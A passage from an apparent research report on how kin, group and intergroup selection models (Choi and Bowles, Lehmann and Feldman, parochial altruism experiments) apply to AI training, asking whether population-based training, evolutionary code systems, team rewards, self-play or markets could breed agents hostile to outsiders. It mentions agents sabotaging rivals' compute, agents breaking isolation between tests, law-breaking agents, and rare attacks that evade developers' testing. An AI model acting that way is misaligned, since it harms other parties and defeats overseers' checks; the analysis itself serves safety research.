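where $r$ is the relatedness between neighbours, $r'$ is the same average with the breeder itself included, and $\varphi$ is the probability that a breeder was born in its patch. The last term is the cost of crowding, since the extra offspring take places from relatives. Over time $r$ settles at $\varphi^2 r'$, and the left side reduces to $-c(1-r)$. The benefit has disappeared, and what remains is negative whenever the act has a cost.

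For example, if there are two breeders per patch, and half of the offspring leave and survive the journey, $r$ is 1/7. Suppose a breeder gives up 1 offspring so that its neighbour has 14 more. It gains 2 through its relatedness to the neighbour but loses 13/7 through crowding, for a net effect of −6/7. If it instead gives up 1 offspring so that the neighbour has 14 fewer, it loses 2 through relatedness and gains 15/7 from the extra room, and the net effect is again −6/7. Changing how many offspring leave changes $r$, but never makes either act worthwhile.

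Rodrigues and colleagues modelled patches that each contain several groups, where breeders can help or harm neighbouring groups. When few offspring move between groups, neighbouring groups are less related, so harming them does less damage to relatives. But few of the attackers' offspring can move into the places that the harm frees. These two effects cancel out, whatever the rate of movement between groups or between patches, so limited dispersal by itself favours neither helping nor harming neighbouring groups.

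The cancellation depends on the assumptions that groups are alike, that each patch has a fixed number of places, and that offspring move singly, at random and at the same rate however crowded their home is. *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* relaxes the last assumption by letting the rate vary with crowding. Staying near relatives then favours helping if offspring are more likely to leave a crowded patch, and works against helping if they are less likely to leave. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2020), in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, show that a similar problem arises between groups. If groups compete mainly with their neighbours, cooperative groups mostly face other cooperative groups, which are hard to beat.

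Some ant queens take workers along to a new nest, which biologists call budding. This breaks the assumption that offspring move singly, and it keeps relatives together without making them compete with everyone else at home. Rodrigues and colleagues expect budding to favour either conflict or tolerance between groups, depending on who settles nearby. If unrelated buds settle in the same patch, members are closely related within groups but not between them, which may favour conflict. If one large bud wins the patch and then splits, neighbouring groups are related too, which may favour tolerance. These predictions come from earlier work on cooperation within groups, as their model did not include budding.

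In the model from *The evolution of intergroup cooperation*, selection can also favour two groups that tolerate each other while disrupting a third. The advantage is greatest where newcomers have settled among residents, because the model assumes newcomers are easier to eliminate. If almost nobody disperses, there are almost no newcomers to attack and the advantage disappears.

### Two ways to run a training round

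Suppose twenty agents each work alone on the same hundred programming problems, and the developer replaces the five lowest scorers with altered copies of the five highest. This is relative scoring, but no agent can affect another's score, so $h$ is zero. An agent that spends time looking for rivals to obstruct might solve 78 problems instead of 80. The other agents solve just as many as before, so the habit can lower the agent's rank but not raise it. The agent might still be copied for its other abilities.

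In another version, the twenty agents share one pool of computing time and the developer ranks them by how many jobs they finish. The agent in fifth place would finish 54 jobs and the agent in sixth place 50. The sixth gives up 2 jobs to block the fifth's access to the pool, and the fifth finishes 10 fewer. The sixth now leads by 48 jobs to 44, so the developer copies it instead of the fifth. If the sixth could also use the blocked time to finish 10 more jobs, it would finish 58, and the attack would be exploitation instead of spite.

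*Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* finds that when entering such a contest is costly, selection in a finite population makes players enter more often and spend more than self-interested players would. Together they may spend more than the prize is worth.

After the first round of copying, at least two agents have the habit of blocking rivals. If one of them blocks the other and takes its place among the top five, the number of top-five agents with the habit stays the same. A variant that recognises its own copies and blocks only other agents avoids such wasted blocks, so aggression toward any rival becomes hostility toward outsiders.

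## Whether cooperation within groups and hostility between them evolve together

An agent that blocks strangers but spares its own copies is hostile to outsiders, yet does nothing to help its own side. Ant workers both fight strangers and help their nestmates. In humans, this combination is called parochial altruism. One explanation for it is that helping insiders and harming outsiders evolved together because each made the other advantageous. If that is right, a developer who selects teams for good teamwork might get hostility to outsiders as well.

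*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) develops this explanation for early humans. Someone who helps the group makes sacrifices that mostly benefit others, and someone hostile to other groups gives up trade and allies and may die in a fight. In the paper's simulations, neither trait does well alone, but the two can spread together by causing wars.

### Four types in twenty groups

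Each individual in the model is either an altruist or not, and either hostile to other groups or tolerant of them.

| | Hostile | Tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | Contributes to the group, refuses peaceful dealings with outsiders, fights in wars | Contributes to the group, deals peacefully with outsiders, does not fight |
| Non-altruist | Contributes nothing, provokes conflict, leaves the fighting to others | Contributes nothing, deals peacefully with outsiders, does not fight |

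Only hostile altruists fight, so "fighters" below means them.

An altruist pays 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members of the group share equally. The altruist gets back less than 0.001 of it. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant member also earns 0.001 from every tolerant member of the other group. An individual in group $i$ that meets group $j$ therefore earns

$$0.02\,f_i^A - 0.01\,A + 0.026\,f_j^T\,T$$

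where $f_i^A$ is the share of altruists in its own group and $f_j^T$ is the share of tolerant members in the other. $A$ is 1 for an altruist and 0 otherwise, and $T$ is 1 for a tolerant individual in a peaceful meeting and 0 otherwise. Without war, a tolerant non-altruist always earns the most.

*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) describes a simulation that starts with 20 groups of 26 tolerant non-altruists. In each generation the groups meet in pairs, and the winners of any war fill the places of the dead with their own children. Members then collect their payoffs and have children in proportion to them. A child takes each trait from either parent at random, so a fighter and a tolerant non-altruist can have children of all four types. A few children mutate. A quarter of the new generation then moves to other groups at random, and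 the cycle repeats 50,000 times.

### One encounter

If $f^T$ is a group's share of tolerant members and $f^F$ its share of fighters, the rules for a meeting are

$$\Pr(\text{hostile}) = 1 - f_i^T f_j^T, \qquad \Pr(\text{war} \mid \text{hostile}) = |\Delta|, \qquad \Delta = f_i^F - f_j^F$$

In a war, the side with more fighters wins with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12|\Delta|$. Otherwise the two sides draw.

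Suppose fighters make up 50% of one group and 30% of the other, and tolerant members make up 40% of the first and 60% of the second. Their meeting is hostile with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76, and it leads to war with probability 0.76 × 0.2 = 0.152. If there is a war, the stronger side wins with probability 0.6. So there is a 24% chance of peaceful dealings, a 61% chance of a standoff in which nobody trades or fights, a 9% chance of conquest and a 6% chance of a bloody draw.

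Each fighter on either side of a war dies with probability 0.14. After a defeat, each surviving member of the losing group dies with probability $2.5|\Delta|$, which is one half in this case. The stronger group would lose about 2 of its 13 fighters, and the weaker about 14 of its 26 members.

A larger gap between the groups makes war more likely, victory more certain and defeat deadlier. The next table compares three pairs of groups with the same total number of fighters, 20.8 out of 52 on average. Two assumptions simplify the arithmetic: each child takes after one parent, and each side replaces its own dead after a draw.

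| Fighters in each group | Chance of war if hostile | Losing side killed | Change in fighters after a win | After a draw | Average per war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 40% | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| 50% and 30% | 0.2 | 52% | +0.8 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| 60% and 20% | 0.4 | 100% | +8.5 | −1.6 | +5.5 |

In the encounter just described, war slightly reduces the number of fighters on average. Lopsided wars are the ones that spread them.

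### Why fighters spread

A fighter on the stronger side of that encounter has a 0.152 × 0.14 = 2.1% chance of dying, while a non-fighter on that side has none. With 13 fighters, the group can expect to take over about 1.24 places from its neighbours. If one fighter stayed hostile but stopped fighting, the group could expect only about 0.80. That fighter therefore gains the group 0.44 of a place by fighting, but split among all 26 members, its own share is 0.017. This is less than the 0.021 it loses by risking its life, even before counting what it gives up by contributing to the group.

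In Choi and Bowles's simulations, too, a fighter could expect substantially more offspring if it became tolerant, selfish or both, even though its group would then be more likely to lose.

Fighters spread anyway because their companions, who get most of the benefit, tend to be fighters too. Evenly matched groups avoid war, so when fighters do go to war, they are usually in the group with more fighters, and they win. In the Price equation, selection within groups works against fighters, but a positive covariance between groups can outweigh it.

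Conquest also gets around the crowding that cancelled the benefits of helping in Peter Taylor's model. Choi and Bowles fixed the size of every group, so a helpful group has no more surviving offspring than a selfish one unless it wins a war and its children can settle elsewhere.

### Two lasting states

Over a long run, the simulated population spends most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, most individuals are tolerant non-altruists, only 4% are fighters, and 24% of meetings between groups are hostile. In the warlike state, two thirds are fighters and three quarters of meetings are hostile. War in the warlike state kills 3.6% of the population each generation, less than a third of the rate Choi and Bowles estimate for real hunter-gatherers from archaeological and ethnographic evidence.

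Chance events can move the population from either state to the other, sometimes in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Wars are most frequent when 40% to 70% of the population are fighters. Above 70%, groups are usually too evenly matched to attack each other.

In Choi and Bowles's model, there is no lasting state in which individuals help their own group and leave other groups alone. Altruism makes a group richer but not larger, so without war, selection never favors it. Choi and Bowles designed the model this way to isolate the effect of war. Their result therefore does not mean that cooperation needs war where productive groups do multiply, as the families in Muir's hen cages did.

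Fighters become rarer when groups are larger or more individuals move between them, because both changes make the groups more alike. Fighters become more common when the winners kill more of the losing side's non-fighters. As the death rate among fighters rises, the share of the population that dies in war first increases, then falls because so few fighters survive that wars become rare.

### Relatedness and the spoils of war

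Lehmann and Feldman, in *War and the evolution of belligerence and bravery*, replaced the simulation with equations in 2008. In their model, groups have $N$ men and $N$ women, and only the men fight. Belligerence makes a man's group more likely to attack, and bravery makes it more likely to win. Both traits reduce the number of offspring he leaves. If groups are large and the winners completely replace a conquered group, belligerence spreads when

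$$\frac{C}{B} < \frac{2\omega(1-m)}{N\left[1-(1-m)^2\right]}$$

Here $C$ is the cost to one man, $B$ is how much likelier the group would be to attack if all its men had the trait, $\omega$ is the attacker's chance of winning, and $m$ is the share of young people who move to another group. When attackers win half the time, the highest cost at which belligerence spreads, as a fraction of $B$, is

| Share who move | 25 men per group | 50 men per group |
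|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 25% | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Doubling group size halves the maximum fitness loss at which selection still favors a behavior, and raising migration from 10% to 25% cuts that maximum by almost two thirds. These effects are in the same direction as those in the simulations.

The two pairs of researchers disagree about the role of relatedness. Choi and Bowles say that preferential association with close kin plays no part in their results, since their groups are quite large and individuals move and mate at random. But when Lehmann and Feldman set relatedness to zero in their equations, selection for belligerence fell markedly, even in large groups. Even if movement is random, members of a group are more related to each other than to the wider population when most people stay where they were born. With 26 members and a quarter of them moving, relatedness within a group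 is roughly 0.05 before counting the effects of war. That is low, but it can still matter because a conquest benefits the whole group at once.

Lehmann and Feldman's model also assumes that fathers' genes control how sons behave. This strengthens selection for bravery, because a father loses less by his son's death than the son does. They estimate that selection could be as little as half as strong if sons controlled their own behaviour.

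Both models also assume that the winners settle on the losers' land. Lehmann (2011), in *The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery*, compared this with a case in which the winners carry off resources and raise more children at home for one generation. Selection for belligerence and bravery was weaker in that case, because the extra children competed with one another. The difference disappeared when nearly all the young moved away. (He also noted that the 2008 equations describe wars fought before the young disperse, although the paper had placed them afterwards.)

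Whether a winning team's habits spread depends on the kind of prize as well as its size. A developer who replaces a losing team with copies of the winners spreads the winners' habits, as conquerors do when they settle on the losers' land. If the developer gave the winners more computing time but no extra copies, victory alone would not spread their habits.

Selection for war does not always weaken as groups grow. In Lehmann's model, if victory depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, selection for bravery fades in larger groups because each individual's bravery makes less difference. If victory depends on the difference between their efforts, group size does not affect the strength of selection.

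### Who fights, and why

Choi and Bowles make the strong assumption that only hostile altruists fight. In their model, tolerant altruists will not even defend their group against an attack, so any group that needs defenders must have altruists who are also hostile to outsiders. This assumption ties cooperation to hostility before the simulation begins.

Cooperation within groups and hostility between them are less closely linked in models that separate the decision to attack from the willingness to fight. In Lehmann and Feldman's model, selection for bravery is at least twice as strong as selection for belligerence, because bravery helps in defence as well as attack. In simulations that treat attack and defence as separate traits, altruism evolves more readily for defence than for attack. Deterrence and risk aversion can also change the outcome substantially, and some populations settle into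 a state in which groups steal from one another and the victims tolerate it.

People also seem to treat attack and defence differently. Lopez (2017), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of War*, gave people descriptions of attacks and defences and asked whether they would join in. Their willingness depended heavily on whether they would be attacking or defending. Competition between groups could therefore produce members who will die for the group but never start a war, although defence is useful only as long as somebody attacks.

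People may also fight for selfish reasons. *Egoism and Altruism in Intergroup Conflict* describes an experiment with two games, one in which people gained personally from conflict and one in which they could only sacrifice for their group. Selfish motives produced about 40% more conflict. Altruistic motives produced more only when a person's fellow group members were also parochial altruists and the other group was aggressive and rich. Robbery for personal gain can spread without altruism, so hostility can evolve in teams whose members do nothing for one another.

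### Whether the two go together in people

Choi and Bowles argued that a warlike disposition, if one exists, could have evolved in this way, but they did not claim to have found genes for war. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) write in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that most scholars now think the genetic version is implausible because of its assumptions about ancestral life. This objection is weaker when the model is applied to software, where a developer decides how many agents move between teams and what happens to the losers.

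Böhm and colleagues tested a cultural version, in which preferences change within a lifetime or over a few generations. They describe a person's preferences as

$$u = x + \alpha x_i + \gamma x_o$$

where $x$ is the person's own payoff, $x_i$ an insider's and $x_o$ an outsider's. Altruism is a positive $\alpha$. Someone who favours insiders has a $\gamma$ smaller than $\alpha$, and someone who would pay to hurt outsiders has a negative $\gamma$.

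Earlier studies usually compared how much people would give up for insiders and for outsiders. A completely selfish person gives nothing to either and so looks unprejudiced. To avoid this, Böhm and colleagues added choices that affected only how much an insider and an outsider received, not the chooser's own payoff. They used both kinds of choice in five studies with 1,121 people in all.

A study of 193 fans of two rival German football clubs suggests that altruism and parochialism are separate dispositions. Fans could help their own side only by also taking money from the other. Fans who were more altruistic contributed more, and so did those who were more parochial. The two measures together predicted contributions better than either alone, but even with age and gender included, they accounted for only 12% of the variation.

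In four of the five samples, however, people who were more altruistic tended to be less parochial, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.62. Across all five studies, 43% of the measurements came from altruists who treated the two groups alike, and only 14% came from altruists who were weakly parochial.

This does not refute Choi and Bowles, who gave the two traits separate genes and no built-in tendency to occur in the same person. Their model implies that both should become more common during long conflicts, and the evidence for that is mixed. Böhm and colleagues studied the Nyangatom, an Ethiopian people who often have deadly clashes with their neighbours. In a border area, 54% had taken part in violent conflict in the previous six months, compared with 16% in an area several days' walk away. People near the border were more altruistic toward other Nyangatom, but no more parochial toward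 a hostile neighbouring group. But 100 of the 111 participants fell into the same "weakly parochial" class, which left little room for a difference to appear.

In the fifth study, 236 Americans made choices about two pairs of groups, the pair they thought was most in conflict and the pair they thought was least in conflict. They were slightly more parochial when they saw more conflict, but no more altruistic. Each half of the prediction therefore held in one study and failed in the other. The researchers could not assign people to live through a conflict, so the border and inland Nyangatom may have differed in ways other than their exposure to it.

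A person could also be more parochial toward one group than another. Choi and Bowles's model does not allow for this, since each individual in it is hostile either to every other group or to none.

### Loyalty and the fear of attack

People can help their own side more without harming the other side more. In *Parochial reciprocity*, Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues (2023) recruited 973 American Democrats to play in teams of three against Republicans. As in Weisel and Böhm's study of football fans, players could keep their points or put them into one of two pools. Both pools helped their own team equally, but one also harmed the other team.

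Players who cared more about their team were no more likely to choose the harmful pool. Players who expected the Republicans to attack were more likely to choose it, but only in the version of the game where a Republican attack could hurt them. When Böhm and colleagues ran a game with the same two kinds of pool for 425 Democrats and Republicans, they did find that altruists contributed a little more to the harmful pool, but the link was weak. Altruism, parochialism, age and gender together accounted for 4% of the variation in harmful contributions, while altruism and parochialism accounted for 21% of the variation in harmless ones.

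Columbus and colleagues see their results as evidence against both Choi and Bowles's account and a similar one that García and van den Bergh proposed in 2011. They read both accounts as implying that people will harm outsiders without any personal incentive. In most earlier experiments, people who could harm outsiders chose not to.

*Parochial Altruism* (Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann, 2016) summarises ten studies with conflicting results. In one by Cacault and colleagues, people harmed a defenceless group even though they could have helped their own group just as much without doing so. Corr and colleagues found that general generosity did not predict favouritism toward insiders. Silva and Mace followed charitable giving in Northern Ireland before, during and after an outbreak of violence, and found that people gave less to both the other community and their own during the violence.

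Some of the disagreement is about words. In *Intuitive Participation in Aggressive Intergroup Conflict*, Böhm (2016) distinguishes weak parochial altruism, a lack of goodwill toward outsiders, from strong parochial altruism, which is ill will toward them. In the experiment he discusses, mentally tired people put more money into a pool that harmed the other group than people who were not tired. They still put more into the harmless pool, so he concludes that they felt less goodwill rather than more hatred. In this report's terms, weak parochial altruism could be either favouritism or exclusion.

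Concern for outsiders can reduce cooperation within a group. Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues (2018), in *Parochial Cooperation in Nested Intergroup Dilemmas Is Reduced When It Harms Out-Groups*, found that people contribute less to their own group when their contributions hurt another. A team of such people would do worse in a contest that rewards only the team's own total. Selection by team score could therefore weaken this reluctance to harm outsiders, even if it never favoured hatred of them.

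### When better teamwork is enough

Competition between teams favours acts that improve a team's standing, whether they help a team-mate or harm a rival. When selection compares a team's total with the average of the others, a team-mate's gain always counts in full, but a rival's loss counts for less as the number of teams grows. In this example, an agent gives up 1 point either to help a team-mate, who gains 3, or to harm a rival, who loses 10.

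| Teams | Gain from helping a team-mate | Gain from harming a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 2 | −0.5 |

With twenty teams, selection favours agents that help their own team and works against those that attack other teams, but with only two teams it favours both, and attackers far more strongly. An agent can both help and attack, so the advantage of helping does not remove the advantage of attacking. If the teams can't reach each other, as in Muir's cages, selection favours only helping.

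Cooperation and hostility are harder to separate when teams must hold on to something that others want. Seltzer (2019), in *The Evolution of Tribalism*, simulated herders who need pasture, which grows everywhere, and water, which collects in wells. Cooperative tribes are better at driving others from a well. In the model, the power of a coordinated force can grow faster than its size, and at the extreme, a force twice as large is four times as powerful. Scarcity increased conflict between tribes, especially when resources were clustered. The advantage in battle strengthened selection for cooperation, even though the most altruistic warriors died more often. A more cooperative tribe has more to gain from fighting over a well, which a single herder could not hold.

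Exclusion of outsiders can evolve without war or scarcity. In the model from *Strategy Assortativity and the Evolution of Parochialism (2021)*, individuals meet others with their own strategy more often than by chance, and a parochialist cooperates only with members of its own group. Suppose that a cooperator loses 1 point and its partner gains 3, that there are two groups of equal size, and that half of all meetings are with someone who has the same strategy. If everyone cooperates with everyone, each individual averages 2 points per meeting. A rare parochialist earns 2 when it meets a parochialist or a cooperator from its own group. When it meets a cooperator from the other group, it receives help without giving any and earns 3. It averages 2.25 points per meeting, so parochialism spreads.

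Parochialists have this advantage only if outsiders keep helping them despite being refused help. If cooperators in the other group recognised parochialists and refused them in return, parochialists would earn nothing from those meetings. Their average payoff would drop to 1.5, and exclusion would no longer spread.

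## What kinds of selection AI agents undergo

Selection favors a habit of harming rivals only if it compares the rivals and they can affect one another's scores. Both conditions usually hold in theoretical models. In practice, developers often compare agents that never interact, and many agents that do interact are on the same side.

### Copying networks by score

In its original form, population-based training compares agents that never meet. Jaderberg and colleagues used it on agents that played Atari games, each in its own copy of the game. Every agent stood a better chance of surviving when others did badly, but none could make the others do worse.

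Developers can use one score to choose which networks to copy and a different score to train them between rounds of copying. For example, they could train agents to do well individually but choose which ones to copy by how well their teams performed.

In 2019, DeepMind applied the method to agents that played capture the flag in teams, and replaced weaker players with copies of stronger ones. These agents competed directly, and one team's loss was the other's gain. But the teams changed from match to match, so a team-mate in one match could be an opponent in the next. Selection favoured agents that beat whoever was on the other side, and there was no lasting group of outsiders.

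AlphaStar, which DeepMind built the same year to play the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league. DeepMind periodically froze copies of the current players and kept them as future opponents. The main players trained against themselves and the frozen copies, facing the hardest copies to beat more often. Other players, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main players or in the whole league. The aim of every match was to harm the opponent, but a frozen player that won often only got more matches and left no descendants. The players improved mostly by training against one another, and very little through the copying of winners.

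### Evolving code

More recent evolutionary systems often copy code instead of networks. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to some problem. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model alters some of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. Only correct programs with top scores join the population, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). Programs like these usually aren't agents. A program that multiplies matrices, for example, can't affect another program's score.

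AlphaEvolve can also divide its programs among "islands" that evolve mostly separately. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, selected among whole islands. It periodically emptied the half of the islands whose best programs were weakest and restarted each with a strong program from a surviving island. This is group-level selection, but the islands had no way to attack each other.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves agents that write software. The system started with a single agent, made up of a fixed language model and the code that gives the model its tools and sets its workflow. In each round, an agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The new version joins an archive if it still runs and can still edit code. After 80 rounds, performance on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, had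 risen from 20% to 50%.

The system favours parents with high scores and few offspring, and every agent in the archive has some chance of being chosen. So a successful lineage doesn't automatically crowd out the others. The agents also take the tests separately, so they have no opportunity to sabotage a competing lineage.

Some later systems make comparison with rivals even less important. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, also vary the code around a fixed model, but they accept a new version only if it solves more tasks without getting worse at others. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), the value of an agent $a$ is

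$$U(a) = \mathbb{E}[r(a,\tau)]$$

where $r$ is 1 if the agent solves task $\tau$ and 0 if it fails. This is just the share of tasks the agent can be expected to solve, and no other agent's result enters into it.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine comes closer to selecting lineages. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search by a measure of each agent's clade (the agent and its descendants). If agents in such a system could interact, selection might favour those that helped their descendants at the expense of other lineages.

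How much an agent can edit also matters. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents cannot edit the rule for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes newer systems, including one called Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications is editable, but this still does not give agents control over which agents get copied. An agent with that control could favour its own lineage without being better at anything.

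Model merging combines existing networks, for example by averaging the weights of several models that developers adapted from the same original. In 2024 the company Sakana AI used an evolutionary search to find good mixtures. It scored the mixtures on standard tests, and they didn't interact with one another. A merged model has several parents, so merging makes lineages harder to tell apart.

### Rewarding a whole team

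Training a team of language-model agents resembles selection on an insect colony. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) train one model to run small organisations. A "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. All the agents share the same weights and differ only in their instructions and in what they have seen so far. Zarov and colleagues write that the weights function "like a gene pool", because training reinforces the specialist roles that succeed.

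The reward belongs to the whole organisation. For most tasks, the developers run 16 attempts and compare each attempt's total reward $R_i$ with the average:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} R_j$$

Many versions also divide by the spread of the rewards. Training makes everything every agent wrote in that attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. An agent that harms a team-mate's work lowers the total and gains nothing by it.

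An attempt would look better if the other 15 went badly, just as a firm looks better when its competitors fail, but one team can't spoil another's work because the attempts run in separate environments. Software keeps those environments separate, and it can fail. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were each supposed to be taking their own test, yet they passed information to one another.

Other developers reward teams differently. Zarov and colleagues note that the makers of Kimi K2.5 trained only the agent in charge and left its subordinates unchanged, partly because it was unclear which agent deserved credit for a result. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) rewards a team only for its final decision, but training still changed which agents took part, which spoke next and how they communicated.

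| Method | What gets copied or changed | What the score depends on | Do candidates meet? | Could harming a rival raise the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population-based training, Atari (2017) | Weights and settings | An agent's own result, compared with others' | No | No, rivals are out of reach |
| Population-based training, capture the flag (2019) | Weights and settings | Winning matches | Yes, in changing teams | Yes |
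| AlphaStar's league (2019) | Weights, with frozen copies as opponents | Winning matches | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Programs | The user's evaluator, then rank | No | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), DarwinX (2026) | The code around a fixed model | Tasks solved | No | No |
| Evolutionary model merging (2024) | Mixtures of weights | Standard tests | No | No |
| Avalon-M1 (2026) | One model's weights | The team's total reward, compared with other attempts | Team-mates do, other attempts don't | Not while attempts stay separate |

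Premise 1 is true of several methods, because they compare agents or teams with each other. But outside competitive games, the candidates in this table cannot harm each other, so premise 3 fails.

### Changing one model instead of choosing among many

In Avalon-M1, training changes how often a single model takes each action. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* compares this kind of gradient training, which adjusts weights in small steps toward a better score, to the development of a single organism. In this comparison, evolution corresponds to people later adopting some models and dropping others.

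The mathematics of the two can be the same, though. Suppose a model uses habit $k$ with probability $p_k$ and earns $R_k$ on average when it does. Under an idealised form of gradient training called the natural policy gradient,

$$\frac{dp_k}{dt} = p_k\,(R_k - \bar{R})$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward across all habits. Biologists use the same equation for the share of a population that has some trait, with offspring in place of reward. If the model uses a habit 10% of the time and earns 6 points with it and 5 without it, $\bar{R}$ is 5.1 and the habit grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Habits can therefore compete inside one model much as variants do in a population.

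Copying an agent spreads its useless and harmful habits along with its useful ones. Gradient training can be more selective, but often isn't. In Avalon-M1, every action by every agent gets the same credit, so if one agent cheats a stranger during a successful attempt, training reinforces the cheating too. This should average out over many attempts, unless cheating is correlated with success.

Some methods assign credit more narrowly. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), one model plays every member of a team. At each turn it produces several possible messages, and the method scores them all and picks one at random to continue the discussion. Credit for a useful statement goes only to the words that express it, not to padding in the same message.

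### When self-play rewards harm

In self-play, a model trains by playing against or alongside copies of itself. This can teach it to harm rivals even if nobody selects among models by copying some and discarding others.

Suppose a model plays both sides of a game, and one side takes 3 points from the other. If the developer scores each side by its own result, the taker's moves earn +3 and become more likely. The loser's moves earn −3, so the model also learns to guard its points. If the developer gives both sides the combined result, taking earns 0, so training doesn't encourage it.

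In both cases the two sides have identical weights, so the opponent is an outsider because of how the developer divides the reward, not because of ancestry. A model trained this way in teams could learn to help copies of itself on its own side and rob copies on the other.

Contests can also escalate, because each side's new skill gives the other a new problem to solve. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites a game of hide-and-seek in which agents learned sophisticated ways to use tools and work together. It also cites an experiment in which repeated play and self-criticism made language-model agents more aggressive in a simple negotiation game.

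By contrast, a shared team reward without direct contests seems to have made agents less aggressive toward outsiders, but no more generous to them. At several points in training, Zarov and colleagues tested their model on a game in which agents could keep tokens, give them to their own team, give them to a pool that helped everyone, or spend them against another team. The share spent against the other team fell from 56% at step 50 to about 2% at steps 150 to 165, then rose to between 10% and 12% near the end. The agents kept more tokens for themselves and gave more to their own team, but never gave more than 1% to the pool that helped everyone.

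Attacks on other teams may have declined during training because they would rarely have earned any reward. This is only a plausible explanation, since no second model was trained on direct competition between teams. Either way, hostility can fall substantially while a model is trained on a team reward. Hostility was also high when training began, which suggests that some of it came from elsewhere, perhaps from the text the model had learned to imitate.

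### Selection by developers and markets

Even if a training method gives models no opportunity to attack rivals, developers and customers still choose among the finished models. Hendrycks expects this to favour selfish systems. In one of his hypothetical examples, some companies tell their agents not to break the law, while less responsible companies tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The less restricted agents have more options and do better whenever breaking the law is advantageous, so competitors adopt them. Hendrycks accepts that evolution can produce cooperation, as it has in ants, but argues that AI development is not such a case.

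Premise 1 holds in a market like this because customers compare products before they choose. There are also few leading developers, and harming a rival is most advantageous when there are few competitors. But the products also need opportunities to harm one another. A shopping agent could steer customers away from a rival's service, whereas a model that only proves theorems would have few such opportunities.

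Hendrycks's argument is about selfishness, which is broader than hostility toward outsiders. An agent that breaks the law for profit may harm anyone in the way, including its own side. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* specifically lists spitefulness toward outside groups among the traits that evolution plausibly favoured in humans, and warns that competitive training could favour such traits in AI. It leaves open whether agents rewarded for beating others become more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for their own results.

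The outcome of selection also depends on the model the agents are built on. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a repeated game of cooperation and let later generations inherit successful strategies. Under the same selection rules, agents built on Claude kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time, those built on GPT-4 began at around 70% and declined, and those built on Gemini were often below 60%.

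### Breeding for docility

The best reason to doubt Hendrycks's conclusion is that developers can choose what to select for. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals such as dogs. Breeding meets the same minimal conditions for natural selection that Hendrycks relies on, but it can produce the opposite of selfishness. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decide which AI systems to develop and release, and will probably weed out those that seem selfish or deceitful.

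They also point out that competition can make a technology safer. An airline that neglects safety, for example, may lose customers. But passengers are protecting themselves, whereas an AI agent's customers may not mind if it harms strangers. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since an army might select AI systems for killing.

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), the journal paper behind the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's warning, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without people directing it. An example of the second is Tierra, a digital world described in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* Its programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved among them. Programs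 could gain an advantage by harming or exploiting competitors because nobody had set a task to reward instead.

Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step toward the second scenario. Boudry replies that the system is still a case of breeding, because its designers chose the coding tests that determine which agents reproduce. He is right on this point, since an agent in that system can change its own code but not the criteria for success.

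Müller and colleagues also object that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so no single breeder is in control. Boudry answers that thousands of people bred dogs and crops without central control, and that breeders who want different things are unlikely to produce one selfish type. Such differences make universal hostility less likely, but some breeders could still select for hostility.

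Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's better objection, in their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), is that breeders can only select on what they observe. They argue that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by outward behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. Suppose an agent attacks an outsider once in 10,000 encounters. A developer who runs 1,000 tests with an outsider present has about a 90% chance of seeing no attack, and would need roughly 30,000 such tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Tests without an outsider would not reveal these attacks, however many the developer ran.

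Breeders can also change traits they never scored, as happened with the aggressive males in Muir's selected line of chickens. By contrast, the people who destroyed aggressive hives in Puerto Rico could easily see which bees were stinging them.

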